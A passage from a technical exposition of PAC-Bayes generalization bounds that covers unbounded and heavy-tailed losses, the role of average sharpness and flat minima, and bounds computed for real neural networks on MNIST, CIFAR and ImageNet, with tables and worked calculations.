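If the training loss is near zero, the margin for the clipped loss is roughly C·D/n. Choosing C to balance this against M_p/C^(p−1) makes the total shrink like (D/n)^((p−1)/p). The rate in n is 1/√n for p = 2 and approaches 1/n as p grows. *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments* develops the method for PAC-Bayes bounds. Rodríguez-Gálvez's thesis, *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024), also covers losses with a finite p-th moment or a finite variance.

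Matthew Holland's 2019 bound replaces the hard threshold with a smooth one from Catoni's work on estimating means. It divides each loss by a scale s, applies the function u − u³/6, which is held constant above u = √2, and multiplies the result by s. A loss of s/10 changes by less than 0.2%, while any loss above 1.41s counts as 0.94s. The bound depends on the KL divergence and ln(1/δ), and assumes known limits on the second and third moments. But it also contains another average of an exponential over the prior, which Alquier notes will slow convergence if the losses are not sub-Gaussian.

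### Non-negative losses

Most losses in machine learning cannot be negative, which makes a much better bound possible. An upper bound on the risk fails only if the training loss is too low, and a few huge losses in the sample can only raise the training loss.

For any x ≥ 0, exp(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2. The two sides are equal at x = 0, and the right-hand side then grows faster, because its slope exceeds that of the left by exp(−x) − 1 + x, which is never negative. Set x = tℓ and average over the data, writing M(h) for the average of ℓ². This gives

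E[exp(−tℓ)] ≤ 1 − tR(h) + t²M(h)/2 ≤ exp( −tR(h) + t²M(h)/2 ).

Multiplying by exp(tR(h)) yields

E[ exp( t(R(h) − ℓ) ) ] ≤ exp( t²M(h)/2 ) for every t > 0.

So every non-negative loss with a finite second moment behaves like a sub-Gaussian loss in the direction that matters, with s² = M(h).

To get a PAC-Bayes bound, apply the change of measure to λ(R(h) − r(h)) − λ²M(h)/(2n). The exponential of this has an average of at most 1 over samples for every model, and so also over any prior. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q at once,

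R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + D/λ + (λ/(2n)) · E_Q[M(h)].

This removes one of the two problems with unbounded losses, since arbitrarily bad models in the prior no longer limit λ. Haddouche and Guedj proved related bounds in 2023 using supermartingales, which are random sequences that do not increase on average. Their bounds hold at every sample size at once, so the learner may decide when to stop collecting data.

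Using the second moment of the loss instead of its maximum can make the bound much tighter. The model from the previous section predicts people's heights with typical errors of 7 centimetres. If the errors are Gaussian, the mean squared error is 0.0049 square metres and the second moment of the loss is 0.000072. The margin in the running example is then 0.0038 square metres, compared with 2.0 when the bound used the largest possible loss of 9.

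The argument also works when the variance is infinite. For p between 1 and 2, x^p/p can replace x²/2, and the margin becomes

M_p^(1/p) · ( pD/((p − 1)n) )^((p−1)/p),

where M_p is an upper limit on the average of ℓ^p. Halving the margin takes four times as much data for p = 2 and eight times as much for p = 1.5. Eshima, Esposito and Paudice (2026), in *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization*, attribute the inequality for a single model to Gholamali Aminian, and extend it from averages to other functions of independent data. They also use it to bound the risk of every model in some infinite classes. Aminian (2026), in *Generalization Bounds Under Heavy-Tailed Losses*, gives PAC-Bayes bounds under the same kind of moment condition.

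Other recent results have the same rate, n^(−(p−1)/p). Aminian, Asadi and colleagues obtained it in *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (2025) for a training objective that gives less weight to very large losses. *Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued $L_p$ Correlation $V_\alpha$* (2026) gives the same rate for the average gap over samples, and states that a finite mean alone guarantees no rate of the form n^(−a).

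Two restrictions remain. The loss needs a known lower bound, which a loss based on the logarithm of a probability density does not have. The inequality also doesn't limit how far the training loss can rise above the expected loss. Eshima and colleagues explain that a single extreme example can dominate the training loss, so the probability of a large deviation in this direction falls only as a power of its size. Proving that the learner does nearly as well as the best model requires some control of these deviations too.

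### The rare, very large loss again

The one-sided inequality does not solve the problem of a loss that is a million with probability one in a million and zero otherwise. The second moment of this loss is a million, so for a single model, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is √(2 × 1,000,000 × 3.0/10,000), about 24.5. If all 10,000 observed losses are zero, the upper limit on the risk is also 24.5, which is correct but far above the true risk of 1. With the same second moment and observations, no valid method can give an upper limit below 17.3.

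But a learner who estimated the second moment from the sample would almost always get zero, and therefore a risk bound of zero.

### Which conditions can data confirm?

These conditions require no statistical evidence. Clipping and smoothing bound the loss by construction, and non-negativity follows from the formula for the loss. A model's loss range B(h) can often be calculated from its weights if the inputs have known limits, as pixel values do.

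A sample can make a tail or moment condition look implausible, but Bahadur and Savage's argument shows that it cannot confirm one. Estimating the second moment with a guarantee requires a limit on something else, such as the fourth moment. For example, to replace the average squared input gradient with its value on the training data, Casado and colleagues have to assume that the squared gradient never exceeds a fixed constant. People who use these bounds therefore need knowledge from outside the sample, such as the physical limits of a measurement.

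| Substitute | What must hold | Margin | Can data confirm it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip the loss at C | nothing further | C√(D/(2n)), for the clipped loss only | not needed |
| Mix in a share α of uniform predictions over V answers | nothing further | at most ln(V/α) · √(D/(2n)), for the smoothed model only | not needed |
| Sub-Gaussian loss | one s for all models | s√(2D/n) | no |
| Sub-gamma loss | one s and one c for all models | s√(2D/n) + cD/n | no |
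| Range for each model | loss of h between 0 and B(h) | (D + ln E_P[exp(λ²B(h)²/(8n))])/λ | not needed if the inputs have known limits |
| Limits on average loss and gradient | b and g for all models, Gaussian inputs within each class, balanced losses | √(2e^b gσ²D/n) | no |
| Finite variance, any loss | variance at most κ for all models | √(κ(1 + χ²)/(nδ)) | no |
| Non-negative loss, finite second moment | a known limit M on E_Q[M(h)] | √(2MD/n) | only the sign of the loss, from its formula |
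| Non-negative loss, p between 1 and 2 | a known limit M_p on the average of ℓ^p | M_p^(1/p) · (pD/((p − 1)n))^((p−1)/p) | only the sign of the loss, from its formula |

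## How does average sharpness enter the bound?

The posterior for a neural network is usually the trained weights with random noise added. The training loss in the bound is then an average over this noise, which equals the trained network's own training loss plus the average rise that the noise causes, called the average sharpness. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues made this connection explicit in 2017, but there was already an older idea that networks generalise better when small changes to their weights raise the loss only slightly.

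### Flat minima and description length

The early argument came from the minimum description length principle, which selects the model that minimises the total number of bits needed to describe the model and correct its errors on the training data. Hinton and van Camp's *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993) applied the principle to networks with Gaussian noise added to their weights. More noise reduces the number of bits needed to describe a weight but increases the number needed to correct the errors.

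Hinton and van Camp showed that a noisy weight takes KL(Q||P) bits to describe, where P is a distribution agreed in advance and Q is the weight's distribution after training. In their argument, a sender transmits a network to a receiver who knows the training inputs but not the outputs. The sender uses random bits to draw a precise weight w from Q and encodes it with P, which takes about −log P(w) bits. The sender also transmits the network's errors, so the receiver can work out the correct outputs, rerun the learning algorithm and recover Q. From Q and w, the receiver can then work out which random bits the sender used. These amount to −log Q(w) bits of extra information, which are subtracted from the length of the message. The net length is log(Q(w)/P(w)), and its average over Q is the KL divergence.

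Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, used a similar argument for flat minima, which are large connected regions of weight space where the error stays roughly constant. They draw a box around the trained weights that is as wide in each direction as the corresponding weight can move without noticeably changing the outputs. Any point in the box is enough to describe the network, so doubling the box's width in every direction saves one bit per weight. Their training method rewards large boxes. On a small noisy task where no classifier could get below 9.27% errors, ten networks trained this way ended at most 0.25 percentage points above that limit, compared with 1.10 to 1.37 points for ten ordinary networks.

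### Worst-case sharpness

*On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) revived the idea for modern networks. Each training step is computed from a batch of examples. Large batches are easier to spread over many processors but often give worse test results. Keskar and colleagues trained six image and speech classifiers with batches of 256 examples, and again with batches of 10% of the training set. Nearly all the networks fitted at least 99% of the training data, but test accuracy was 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points lower with large batches.

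*On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* defines sharpness using the largest cross-entropy loss in a small box around the trained weights, in which weight wᵢ may move by up to ε(|wᵢ| + 1). Sharpness is the increase from the loss at the centre to this maximum, divided by one plus the loss at the centre and multiplied by 100. For a deep convolutional network on CIFAR10 with ε = 0.001, sharpness was 8.7 after small-batch training and 925 after large-batch training, with test accuracies of 89.2% and 87.3%. The search for the largest loss stopped after ten iterations, so the true maxima may be higher.

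The experiment showed that sharpness and test accuracy varied together when the batch size changed, but not that sharpness caused the difference in accuracy. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) attributes the accuracy gap to large-batch training making fewer weight updates. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) reports that adapting the number of updates can remove the gap completely.

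Keskar and colleagues also found that the loss around the large-batch solutions rose steeply in only about 5% of directions. Worst-case sharpness depends only on the steepest direction. Because PAC-Bayes bounds concern models drawn at random from Q, they contain average sharpness, which depends on all directions.

### Splitting the bound

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, take a trained network with weights w and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight. The noisy weights form the posterior Q. The prior P is a Gaussian with the same σ, centred at zero, so KL(Q||P) is ‖w‖²/(2σ²). Write r(w) for the training loss of the network without noise. Adding and subtracting r(w) in a PAC-Bayes bound gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

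R(Q) ≤ r(w) + [ r(Q) − r(w) ] + 4 √( ( ‖w‖²/(2σ²) + ln(2n/δ) ) / n ).

The term in square brackets is the average sharpness. The split only shows where sharpness was already present in the bound. It does not make the bound tighter, because r(w) cancels.

The left-hand side of the bound is the population risk of the noisy network, so bounding the risk of the trained network itself takes a further argument.

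Neyshabur and colleagues conclude that sharpness alone cannot guarantee generalisation. With tiny noise, the average sharpness of almost any network is near zero, but the norm term is then huge because σ² is in its denominator. Low sharpness is therefore evidence of generalisation only if the noise was large compared with the weights.

The constant 4 is a result of simplification. They start from an older bound,

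R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + √( r(Q)K ) + K, with K = 2( KL(Q||P) + ln(2n/δ) )/(n − 1).

If K is below 1, the last two terms add up to at most 2√K because the loss is at most 1, and 2√K is less than the square-root term with the 4. If K is 1 or more, the simplified bound exceeds 1, so it holds trivially, again because the loss is at most 1. The simplification loses the faster rate that the older bound has when the noisy network's training loss is small. Neyshabur's doctoral thesis, *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017), gives the constant as 2√2, with n − 1 in place of n.

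### The Hessian approximation

For small noise, a Taylor expansion links average sharpness to curvature. Let H be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights, and let ν be the noise. Then

r(w + ν) ≈ r(w) + (gradient) · ν + ½ νᵀHν.

The gradient term averages to zero because the noise has mean zero, even if training has not quite reached a minimum. In νᵀHν, the products of noise on two different weights also average to zero, and the square of the noise on one weight averages to σ². This leaves

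average sharpness ≈ (σ²/2) · T,

where T is the trace of the Hessian, the sum of its diagonal entries and also of its eigenvalues. Worst-case sharpness at a minimum depends mainly on the largest eigenvalue. A network with one eigenvalue of 100 and the rest zero has the same average sharpness as one with a hundred eigenvalues of 1. Its worst-case sharpness over a small ball is a hundred times larger.

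The approximation leaves out higher-order terms, which can matter a lot. In *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) write the expected noisy loss exactly, as the trace term plus a remainder, for transformers that fit their training data perfectly. They then bound the risk of transformers that learn functions of bit strings, assuming that training finds weights whose norm and sharpness are no greater than those of a solution they construct by hand. In one case with 20 input bits, the bound is informative from 8,192 examples if they estimate the remainder numerically, but only from about two billion if they use their proven limit on it.

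### Choosing the noise level

A larger σ raises the sharpness term and lowers the norm term. Ignoring the logarithm and taking r(w) = 0, the bound is approximately

σ²T/2 + A/σ, with A = 4‖w‖/√(2n).

Its derivative with respect to σ, σT − A/σ², is zero when σ³ = A/T. At that point, A/σ equals σ²T, so the norm term is exactly twice the sharpness term. The total is

(3/2) · ( 8‖w‖²T/n )^(1/3).

For a weight vector of length 10 and 50,000 examples, a trace of 1 gives a best σ of 0.50 and a total of 0.38. With a trace of 100, the best σ is 0.11 and the total is 1.75, which is vacuous. Much of this looseness comes from the constant. The table shows the minimum of three versions of the bound under the same approximations.

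| Version | Minimum over σ | Trace 1 | Trace 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neyshabur and colleagues, with the constant 4 | (3/2)(8‖w‖²T/n)^(1/3) | 0.38 | 1.75 |
| McAllester's bound with modern constants | (3/2)(‖w‖²T/(4n))^(1/3) | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| The older bound before simplification | 3(‖w‖²T/(2n))^(1/2) | 0.09 | 0.95 |

In all three, the norm and the trace appear only as the product ‖w‖²T. If a change of units made every weight ten times larger without changing the predictions, the trace would fall by a factor of 100 and the product would stay the same. The trace alone also changes when two layers of a ReLU network are rescaled in opposite directions. In *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026) credit this objection to Dinh and colleagues.

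The best σ in these examples is too large to be realistic for a large network. In a network with 1,649,402 parameters and a weight vector of length 10, a typical weight is about 0.008. Noise with σ = 0.5 would be far larger, and the quadratic approximation would be meaningless. Even bringing the norm term in McAllester's bound below 1 requires σ to exceed ‖w‖/(2√n), or 0.022, which is nearly three times the typical weight. This problem arises generally when a network has many more weights than examples and every weight gets the same noise. Centring the prior at the initial weights w₀ helps, because ‖w − w₀‖ then replaces ‖w‖ in the bound, and training may move the weights by much less than ‖w‖.

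### The price of choosing σ afterwards

The best σ depends on the trained weights and the trace, which are unknown before training. The learner may choose the posterior's noise freely, but the prior must not depend on the data, and here both have the same σ. Hinton and van Camp faced a version of this problem in 1993 and fitted the prior's mean and variance to the trained weights. They called the result "a funny kind of prior" and did not count the bits needed to communicate the two numbers.

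Dziugaite and Roy, following earlier work by John Langford and Rich Caruana, list possible prior variances c · exp(−j/b) for j = 1, 2, 3, …, with b and c fixed in advance. They give the j-th variance a share 6/(π²j²) of the failure probability δ. These shares add up to 1, so the bound holds for all the variances at once. Using the j-th variance adds a small term, ln(π²j²/6), to the KL divergence in the bound.

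With c = 1 and b = 100, neighbouring variances differ by 1%. In the example with trace 1, choosing σ adds 10.4 to a KL divergence of 198, which raises the bound with the constant 4 from 0.387 to 0.393 when the logarithm is included. With trace 100, it adds 12.7 to a KL divergence of about 4,270. A much coarser list would also work, since a σ that is 10% from the best value raises the total by only about 1%.

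The learner could instead keep one prior variance and adjust only the posterior's, but this adds a lot to the KL divergence for large networks. If the posterior's variance is a times the prior's, the general formula for Gaussians adds (a − 1 − ln a)/2 to the KL divergence for every weight. With a = 0.9, that is only 0.0027 per weight, but 4,400 in total for 1,649,402 weights. The number of parameters cancels out of the KL divergence only when the two variances match.

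### Which loss is sharp?

The theorem and the Hessian approximation need different losses. The theorem requires a loss between 0 and 1, and counting errors satisfies this. But the error count changes only in jumps, so its Hessian is zero wherever it exists, and the approximation σ²T/2 would give every network an average sharpness of zero.

The actual average sharpness of the error count is not zero, but it does not scale quadratically with the noise level σ. Consider a linear classifier that classifies an example correctly with a margin of 1, where the input vector has length 1. Gaussian noise on the weights flips the prediction with probability 2.3% at σ = 0.5 and 0.003% at σ = 0.25. Halving σ therefore divides the sharpness by about 700, whereas it would divide a quadratic by 4.

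Researchers usually compute sharpness from cross-entropy, which has a useful Hessian. But cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the theorem does not apply to it without one of the substitutes for boundedness described above. Neyshabur and colleagues use one symbol for "expected loss" and do not distinguish bounded from unbounded losses. Neyshabur's thesis defines the same symbol as the error rate. With that definition the bound holds, but the Hessian formula does not help to evaluate it. Lintilhac and Shaikh avoid the problem by using squared error with bit-string inputs and weights of limited size, so their loss has an upper limit.

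There is a way to use both losses correctly. Since the error count never exceeds cross-entropy measured in bits, one can apply the theorem to the error count and then replace the noisy network's training error with its cross-entropy, which gives

error rate of the noisy network ≤ r(w) + average sharpness + norm term,

where r(w) and the average sharpness are now in bits. The unbounded loss appears only in an average over the training data, which one can compute or estimate by sampling noise, so its exponential moment does not matter. Dziugaite and Roy use the same replacement when they train, and then evaluate the guarantee for the error rate.

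Replacing the error rate with cross-entropy in bits makes the bound looser. Changing from natural logarithms to bits multiplies the trace of the Hessian by 1.44. If noise makes a ten-class network guess at random, its error rate is 90% but its cross-entropy is at least 3.3 bits.

Cross-entropy also makes both the sharpness and the norm depend on when training stops. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can still reduce its loss by scaling up its outputs, which drives the weights towards infinity. Neyshabur and colleagues point out that the norm then mostly reflects how long training ran. The curvature also changes. For two classes, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the score is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class. This is 0.0066 at a score of 5 and 0.000045 at a score of 10. A minimum can therefore look flatter after longer training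 even if no prediction changes.

### Bounding the sharpness itself

Neyshabur and colleagues also bound average sharpness in a ReLU network with many layers, using three conditions in their Theorem 1. Successive layers must not nearly cancel each other, which a constant μ measures. Only a few units can be so close to their switching point that a little noise turns them on or off. No unit can have incoming weights much larger than the average in its layer. They checked the conditions on a network with ten layers of 1,000 units trained on MNIST and found μ of at least 1/4, with similarly moderate constants for the other two.

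The proof bounds how far noise can move the network's outputs, then multiplies by a constant C_L to bound the change in loss. The paper never defines C_L, but this step works only if C_L is a Lipschitz constant, the most the loss can change per unit change in the outputs. A loss that counts errors has no finite Lipschitz constant because it jumps. Cross-entropy has a Lipschitz constant of √2 but is unbounded, so the PAC-Bayes step that follows does not apply to it.

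The theorem is correct for a loss that lies between 0 and 1 and can't change too fast, such as cross-entropy clipped at one bit. Where this loss is below one bit, the correct class has a probability above 1/2, which limits the loss's rate of change to C_L = 1/(√2 ln 2), about 1.02. The clipped loss is never below the error count, so the theorem also bounds the error rate of the noisy network. The version in Neyshabur's thesis uses different symbols for the loss on the two sides, which suggests an error rate on the left and a smoother loss on the right. That reading works if the smoother loss is never below the error count.

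They describe the result as free of the exponential dependence on depth found in earlier bounds. After they set the noise in proportion to each layer's weights, the second term becomes

√( ( L²d/(μ⁴σ²) + ln(2n/δ) ) / n )

for a network with L layers and d weights, where σ is now a relative noise level. The number of weights has returned. For the MNIST network, with L = 10, d of about 10 million and 60,000 examples, the term is about 130 at σ = 1 even if μ is 1, and about 2,000 if μ is 1/4. The theorem therefore identifies properties that reduce sharpness, but it gives no informative guarantee for the network on which they checked its conditions.

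### Does the combination track generalisation?

Neyshabur and colleagues tested the measures on three phenomena that a good explanation should cover: the difference between true and random labels, the difference between good and bad solutions that both fit the data, and the improvement from widening a network.

They varied the noise level and plotted average sharpness against the KL divergence for each network. A lower curve means that the network tolerates the same noise at a smaller KL divergence. They did not compute the bound itself, because they considered the way it combines sharpness and norm too loose.

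The noise in these plots had standard deviation α(10|wᵢ| + 1) for weight wᵢ, and they calculated the KL divergence as if the prior had the same standard deviations. But a prior that copies them from the trained weights depends on the data, and choosing the prior from a short list of candidates cannot fix this when every weight has its own value. A weight of 0.1 gets twice the noise of a weight of zero. If the prior had standard deviation α throughout, the mismatch would add 0.81 to the KL divergence for each such weight, or 810,000 for a million of them. The measure also limits the effect of large weights, since no weight can contribute more than 1/(200α²). The plots therefore compare networks using a quantity inspired by PAC-Bayes, not a valid bound.

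For the first test, they trained VGG networks, a standard convolutional design, on parts of CIFAR10 with either true or random labels until the training error was zero. Worst-case sharpness ranked the two kinds of network correctly in the larger cases. In the smaller ones, it was lower for random labels than for true labels, even though networks trained on random labels cannot generalise. The curves of sharpness against KL divergence were clearly lower for true labels. With random labels, the curves also rose much more as the number of examples grew, as one would expect if the network has to memorise each example.

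The second test used 10,000 correctly labelled CIFAR10 images mixed with varying numbers of randomly labelled ones. The networks fitted all their training data, so they all had zero error on the same 10,000 images, but their test error rose with the number of randomly labelled images. PAC-Bayes theory allows this set-up because the posterior may depend on anything, including the randomly labelled images. Worst-case sharpness again did poorly. The joint measure of norm and average sharpness ranked the networks correctly, since those with higher test error had larger norms at the same average sharpness.

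The joint measure failed the third test, which used networks with one hidden layer, trained on MNIST with different numbers of hidden units. Thirty-two units were enough to fit the training data, yet test error kept falling as the networks grew. The joint measure also fell up to 128 units, but it no longer matched the improvement in wider networks. Two of the norm-based measures rose beyond that width, and the others could not explain the improvement after accounting for the number of hidden units in their formulas.

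One possible reason is that the prior is centred at zero. A wider network starts with more random weights, and with this prior all of them add to the norm, even those that training hardly moved. Dziugaite and Roy allow the prior for such networks to be centred elsewhere.

Neyshabur and colleagues concluded that some combination of average sharpness and norm captures much of how networks generalise, but added that there was "no clear choice yet". Their evidence was a few families of networks compared by eye on small image datasets. In the first two tests, random labels caused the poor generalisation, so the differences in generalisation were much larger than those between two reasonable ways of training on clean data.

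## How tight are the bounds computed for real neural networks?

Researchers have computed informative bounds for networks with millions of weights, but most of these bounds are several times larger than the networks' real error rates. The much tighter ones use part of the training data to choose the prior, which makes them resemble a held-out test. A bound is informative if it is below the error rate of uniform guessing, which is 50% for two classes, 90% for ten, and 99.9% for ImageNet's thousand.

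### Langford and Caruana's sensitivity method

John Langford and Rich Caruana computed PAC-Bayes bounds in 2002 for neural networks with two hidden units, trained on several hundred examples. As Dziugaite and Roy describe the method, it changes one weight of a trained network at a time to find the largest change that raises the training error by no more than about 1%. The posterior is a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, with more noise on the weights that tolerate larger changes. A single constant then scales all the noise so that the noisy network's training error also stays within about 1% of the original. The prior is a Gaussian centred at zero with the same variance for every weight, and a union bound accounts for choosing that variance afterwards.

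The method meets the bounded-loss requirement because it uses the error count throughout. Large networks are the obstacle. In a network with far more weights than it needs, changing any one weight often has almost no effect on the training error, so the test does not identify which weights matter more than others, even though changing thousands of them together can still ruin the network's accuracy.

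### Dziugaite and Roy's bounds on MNIST

Dziugaite and Roy replaced the one-at-a-time test with gradient descent on the bound. They turned MNIST into a two-class problem, digits 0 to 4 against digits 5 to 9, with 55,000 training images and 10,000 test images. They trained fully connected ReLU networks with one to three hidden layers in the usual way for 20 passes through the data. This brought the training error to 0.2% or less.

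A second round of optimisation then ran for 200,000 further steps to minimise the square-root form of the bound. The posterior was a Gaussian with a separate mean and variance for each weight, and the optimiser adjusted all of these together with the prior's single variance. The logistic loss (the rescaled two-class cross-entropy described earlier) replaced the error count during optimisation, but the certificate itself uses the error count, so the theorem applies.

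Giving each weight its own variance helps because a weight that hardly matters can keep the prior's mean and variance, adding nothing to the KL divergence. The smallest one-hidden-layer network has 471,000 weights and biases and a KL divergence of 5,144, an average of 0.011 per parameter.

Dziugaite and Roy centred the prior on the random weights from which training started, because swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, leaves a network's predictions unchanged. A layer of 600 units can be reordered in 600! ways. With a prior centred at zero, spreading the posterior over all these orderings could lower the KL divergence by up to ln(600!), about 3,240, but nobody has a practical way to calculate the result. Random initialisation already sets one ordering, and training is unlikely to change it, so a prior centred there avoids much of this excess divergence. They report that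 this led to much better bounds than a prior centred at zero.

The bound is valid only after two more steps. The optimiser treated the prior variance as a continuous number, so they rounded it to a value on a list fixed in advance, 0.1 · exp(−j/100) for whole numbers j. They also could not calculate the average training error over the posterior exactly, so they drew 150,000 networks from the posterior, averaged their errors, and used the coin-toss bound to get an upper limit on the true average. This limit was only 0.001 to 0.002 above the sampled average. The PAC-Bayes bound fails with probability at most 2.5% and the sampling bound with probability at most 1%, so each result holds with probability at least 96.5%.

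| Hidden layers | Parameters | KL divergence | Training error, noisy network | Test error, noisy network | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 471,000 | 5,144 | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.161 |
| 1,200 | 943,000 | 5,977 | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.179 |
| 300, 300 | 326,000 | 5,791 | 0.027 | 0.034 | 0.170 |
| 600, 600 | 832,000 | 6,534 | 0.028 | 0.033 | 0.186 |
| 1,200, 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 0.029 | 0.035 | 0.223 |
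| 600, 600, 600 | 1,193,000 | 7,861 | 0.027 | 0.032 | 0.201 |
| 600, random labels | 472,000 | 201,131 | 0.112 | 0.503 | 1.352 |

With true labels, the bounds are roughly five to six times the noisy networks' test errors. They are well below 0.5, even though one network has six times as many parameters as training examples and the other five have at least eight times as many. Without noise, the networks had test errors of 0.013 to 0.018, so the noise about doubles the error.

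The first row is easy to check by hand. The logarithmic terms, including the price of choosing the prior variance, add about 27 to the KL divergence if that variance stays near its starting value of exp(−6). Dividing 5,171 by 54,999 gives a complexity of 0.094. The square-root form then gives

0.028 + √(0.094/2) = 0.245.

Inverting the two-coin divergence instead gives the R for which kl(0.028, R) = 0.094. This is R = 0.161, where the two terms are −0.049 and 0.143, which add up to 0.094. Inversion therefore lowers the bound by about a third for the same network. The same calculation reproduces the other five bounds for true labels to within 0.006.

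The value for random labels, unlike the others, is the square-root term alone, without the training error. Inverting the bound, which never gives a value above 1, would give 0.989. That is useless for a two-class problem, where guessing is right half the time. The KL divergence is also far larger than it needs to be. A list of 55,000 random binary labels has an information content of 55,000 · ln 2, about 38,000, which is less than a fifth of the 201,131 that the optimiser reached.

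### Counting bits

Another way to get a small KL divergence is to find a short description of the trained network. Under the description-length prior from the Occam bound, a single network that takes b bits to describe has a KL divergence of b ln 2. If the network makes no training errors, the inverted bound is, apart from small logarithmic terms,

R ≤ 1 − 2^(−b/n).

The bound therefore depends on the number of bits per training example. At one bit per example the bound is 50%, which is the true error rate of a network that has memorised random two-class labels. At a tenth of a bit it is 6.7%.

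Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, applied this idea to ordinary compression methods. On the full ten-class MNIST, they compressed LeNet-5, a small convolutional network with 431,000 parameters, to 8.1 KiB by removing all but 1.5% of the weights and rounding the rest to 16 possible values. Adding noise to the remaining weights did not noticeably hurt accuracy. As in Hinton and van Camp's coding argument, a network that tolerates noise needs fewer bits, and this reduced the effective size to 6.23 KiB. That is 0.85 bits per training image, for which the formula gives a bound of 45% on the error rate. The paper reported a bound of 46%.

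For ImageNet, Zhou and colleagues used a compact network called MobileNet, pruned by two thirds. Its effective size was 350 KiB, or about 2.2 bits for each of the 1.28 million training images. With a training error of 35%, this gave an error bound of 96.5%. The bound was 89% under a looser criterion, which requires only that the right answer be among the network's five best guesses. Both bounds are only slightly better than guessing. Zhou and colleagues calculated that a network with 10% training error and 30% test error would need an effective size of about 30 KiB for a sharp bound. The inverted bound for that case is about 32%.

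Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, got close to that size by building the compression into training. They write the network's weights as

θ = θ₀ + Pw,

where θ₀ is the random starting point, P is a random matrix and w is a much shorter list of numbers. Both θ₀ and P are fixed before training, so only w has to be described. Training also learns a small set of allowed values for w, and a variable-length code gives shorter codewords to the more common values. A list of 1,000 numbers at 2.5 bits each takes 2,500 bits, and a table of seven allowed values adds fewer than 200 more. The learner can try several lengths for w and keep the best, since stating the choice costs only a few extra bits.

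The smallest MNIST description took 0.38 KB, about a twentieth of a bit per image. The bound would be 3.5% if the network made no training errors, but the published bound is 11.6%, mainly because so short a description no longer fits all the training data. The same trade-off is severe on ImageNet, where the description shrank to 46.3 KB but the bound improved only to 93.5% or 94.1% (the paper gives both). The size and the bound together imply that the compressed network misclassifies roughly three quarters of its training images.

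| Dataset | Uniform guessing | Prior chosen without data | Prior from another dataset | Prior from part of the same data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 11.6% | 9.0% | 1.4% |
| FashionMNIST | 90% | 32.8% | 28.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 58.2% | 35.1% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99% | 94.6% | 81.3% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 99.9% | 93.5% | – | 40.9% |

All these figures from Lotfi and colleagues are Catoni bounds on the compressed network's error rate, which is already a bounded loss. In the fourth column, the starting point θ₀ is a network trained on a different dataset, such as ImageNet for the two CIFAR sets. This helps when the old task resembles the new one, because the new weights then need a shorter description.

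García-Pérez and colleagues present their 2025 bounds as the first non-vacuous ones for neural networks on CIFAR-10, but the 58.2% bound in the table dates from 2022.

### Learning the prior from part of the data

The last column of the table has by far the smallest numbers. It uses the sample-splitting that Guedj describes. A network trained on the first part of the training data becomes the centre of the prior. The training error in the bound is computed on the second part, and n is the number of examples in that part. The posterior may still be trained on all the data.

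*On the Role of Data in PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) gives a theoretical reason for learning the prior from part of the training data. For a fixed learning method, the prior that minimises the average KL divergence is the average of the posteriors the method would produce over all possible training samples. Computing this prior requires knowing the data distribution, and even then the resulting bound can be looser than one whose prior also uses part of the training data.

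One example is a linear classifier that makes one pass through 100 examples, taking a step of size 1/t on the t-th. Each input contains a clear signal and many dimensions of pure noise, and the noise accumulates in the weights. The t-th example contributes variance proportional to 1/t², so the first 24 examples account for 98% of it. A prior fixed before seeing the data cannot depend on their noise, and even the best such prior gives a bound above 1. If the prior may depend on the first 24 examples, the bound drops to about 0.15.

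Dziugaite and colleagues trained one network on all the data and another on an initial fraction of it, with the same random start and the same order of examples at the beginning. The two ended with similar weights, and the more data they shared, the more similar the weights were. This makes ‖w − w₀‖² small when w₀ comes from the partial run. For a Gaussian posterior centred on the weights found by ordinary training, their best MNIST bound was about 11%. They also minimised the bound directly. For ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, this gave a randomised predictor with an error rate of about 20% and a bound of about 23%, while ordinary training without extra techniques gave an error rate of about 16%.

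Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, trained networks by minimising several versions of the bound. With a prior centred on random weights, a convolutional network on ten-class MNIST had a bound of 21.7% and a test error of 5.1%. Ordinary training of the same architecture gave a test error of 0.9%, so minimising the bound with this prior made the network much less accurate. With a prior learned from half of the data, the bound was 1.55% and the test error 1.04%.

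For training they used cross-entropy with every probability kept at or above 0.00001. The largest possible loss is then ln(100,000), about 11.5, and dividing by it gives a loss between 0 and 1. They certified both this loss and the error rate, and the large range made the cross-entropy bound much less useful. A fully connected network with a random prior had a bound of 31.6% on its error rate, compared with 90% for guessing. With the same posterior, its bound on cross-entropy was 0.2033 on the scaled loss, or 2.34 in natural units, which is vacuous because a uniform guess achieves 2.30.

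Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues chose the prior variance, learning rate and other settings that gave the best certificate. Accounting for this search with a union bound over even 42 million combinations would add only ln(42,000,000)/30,000, about 0.0006, to the complexity term.

### Is a learned prior just a held-out test?

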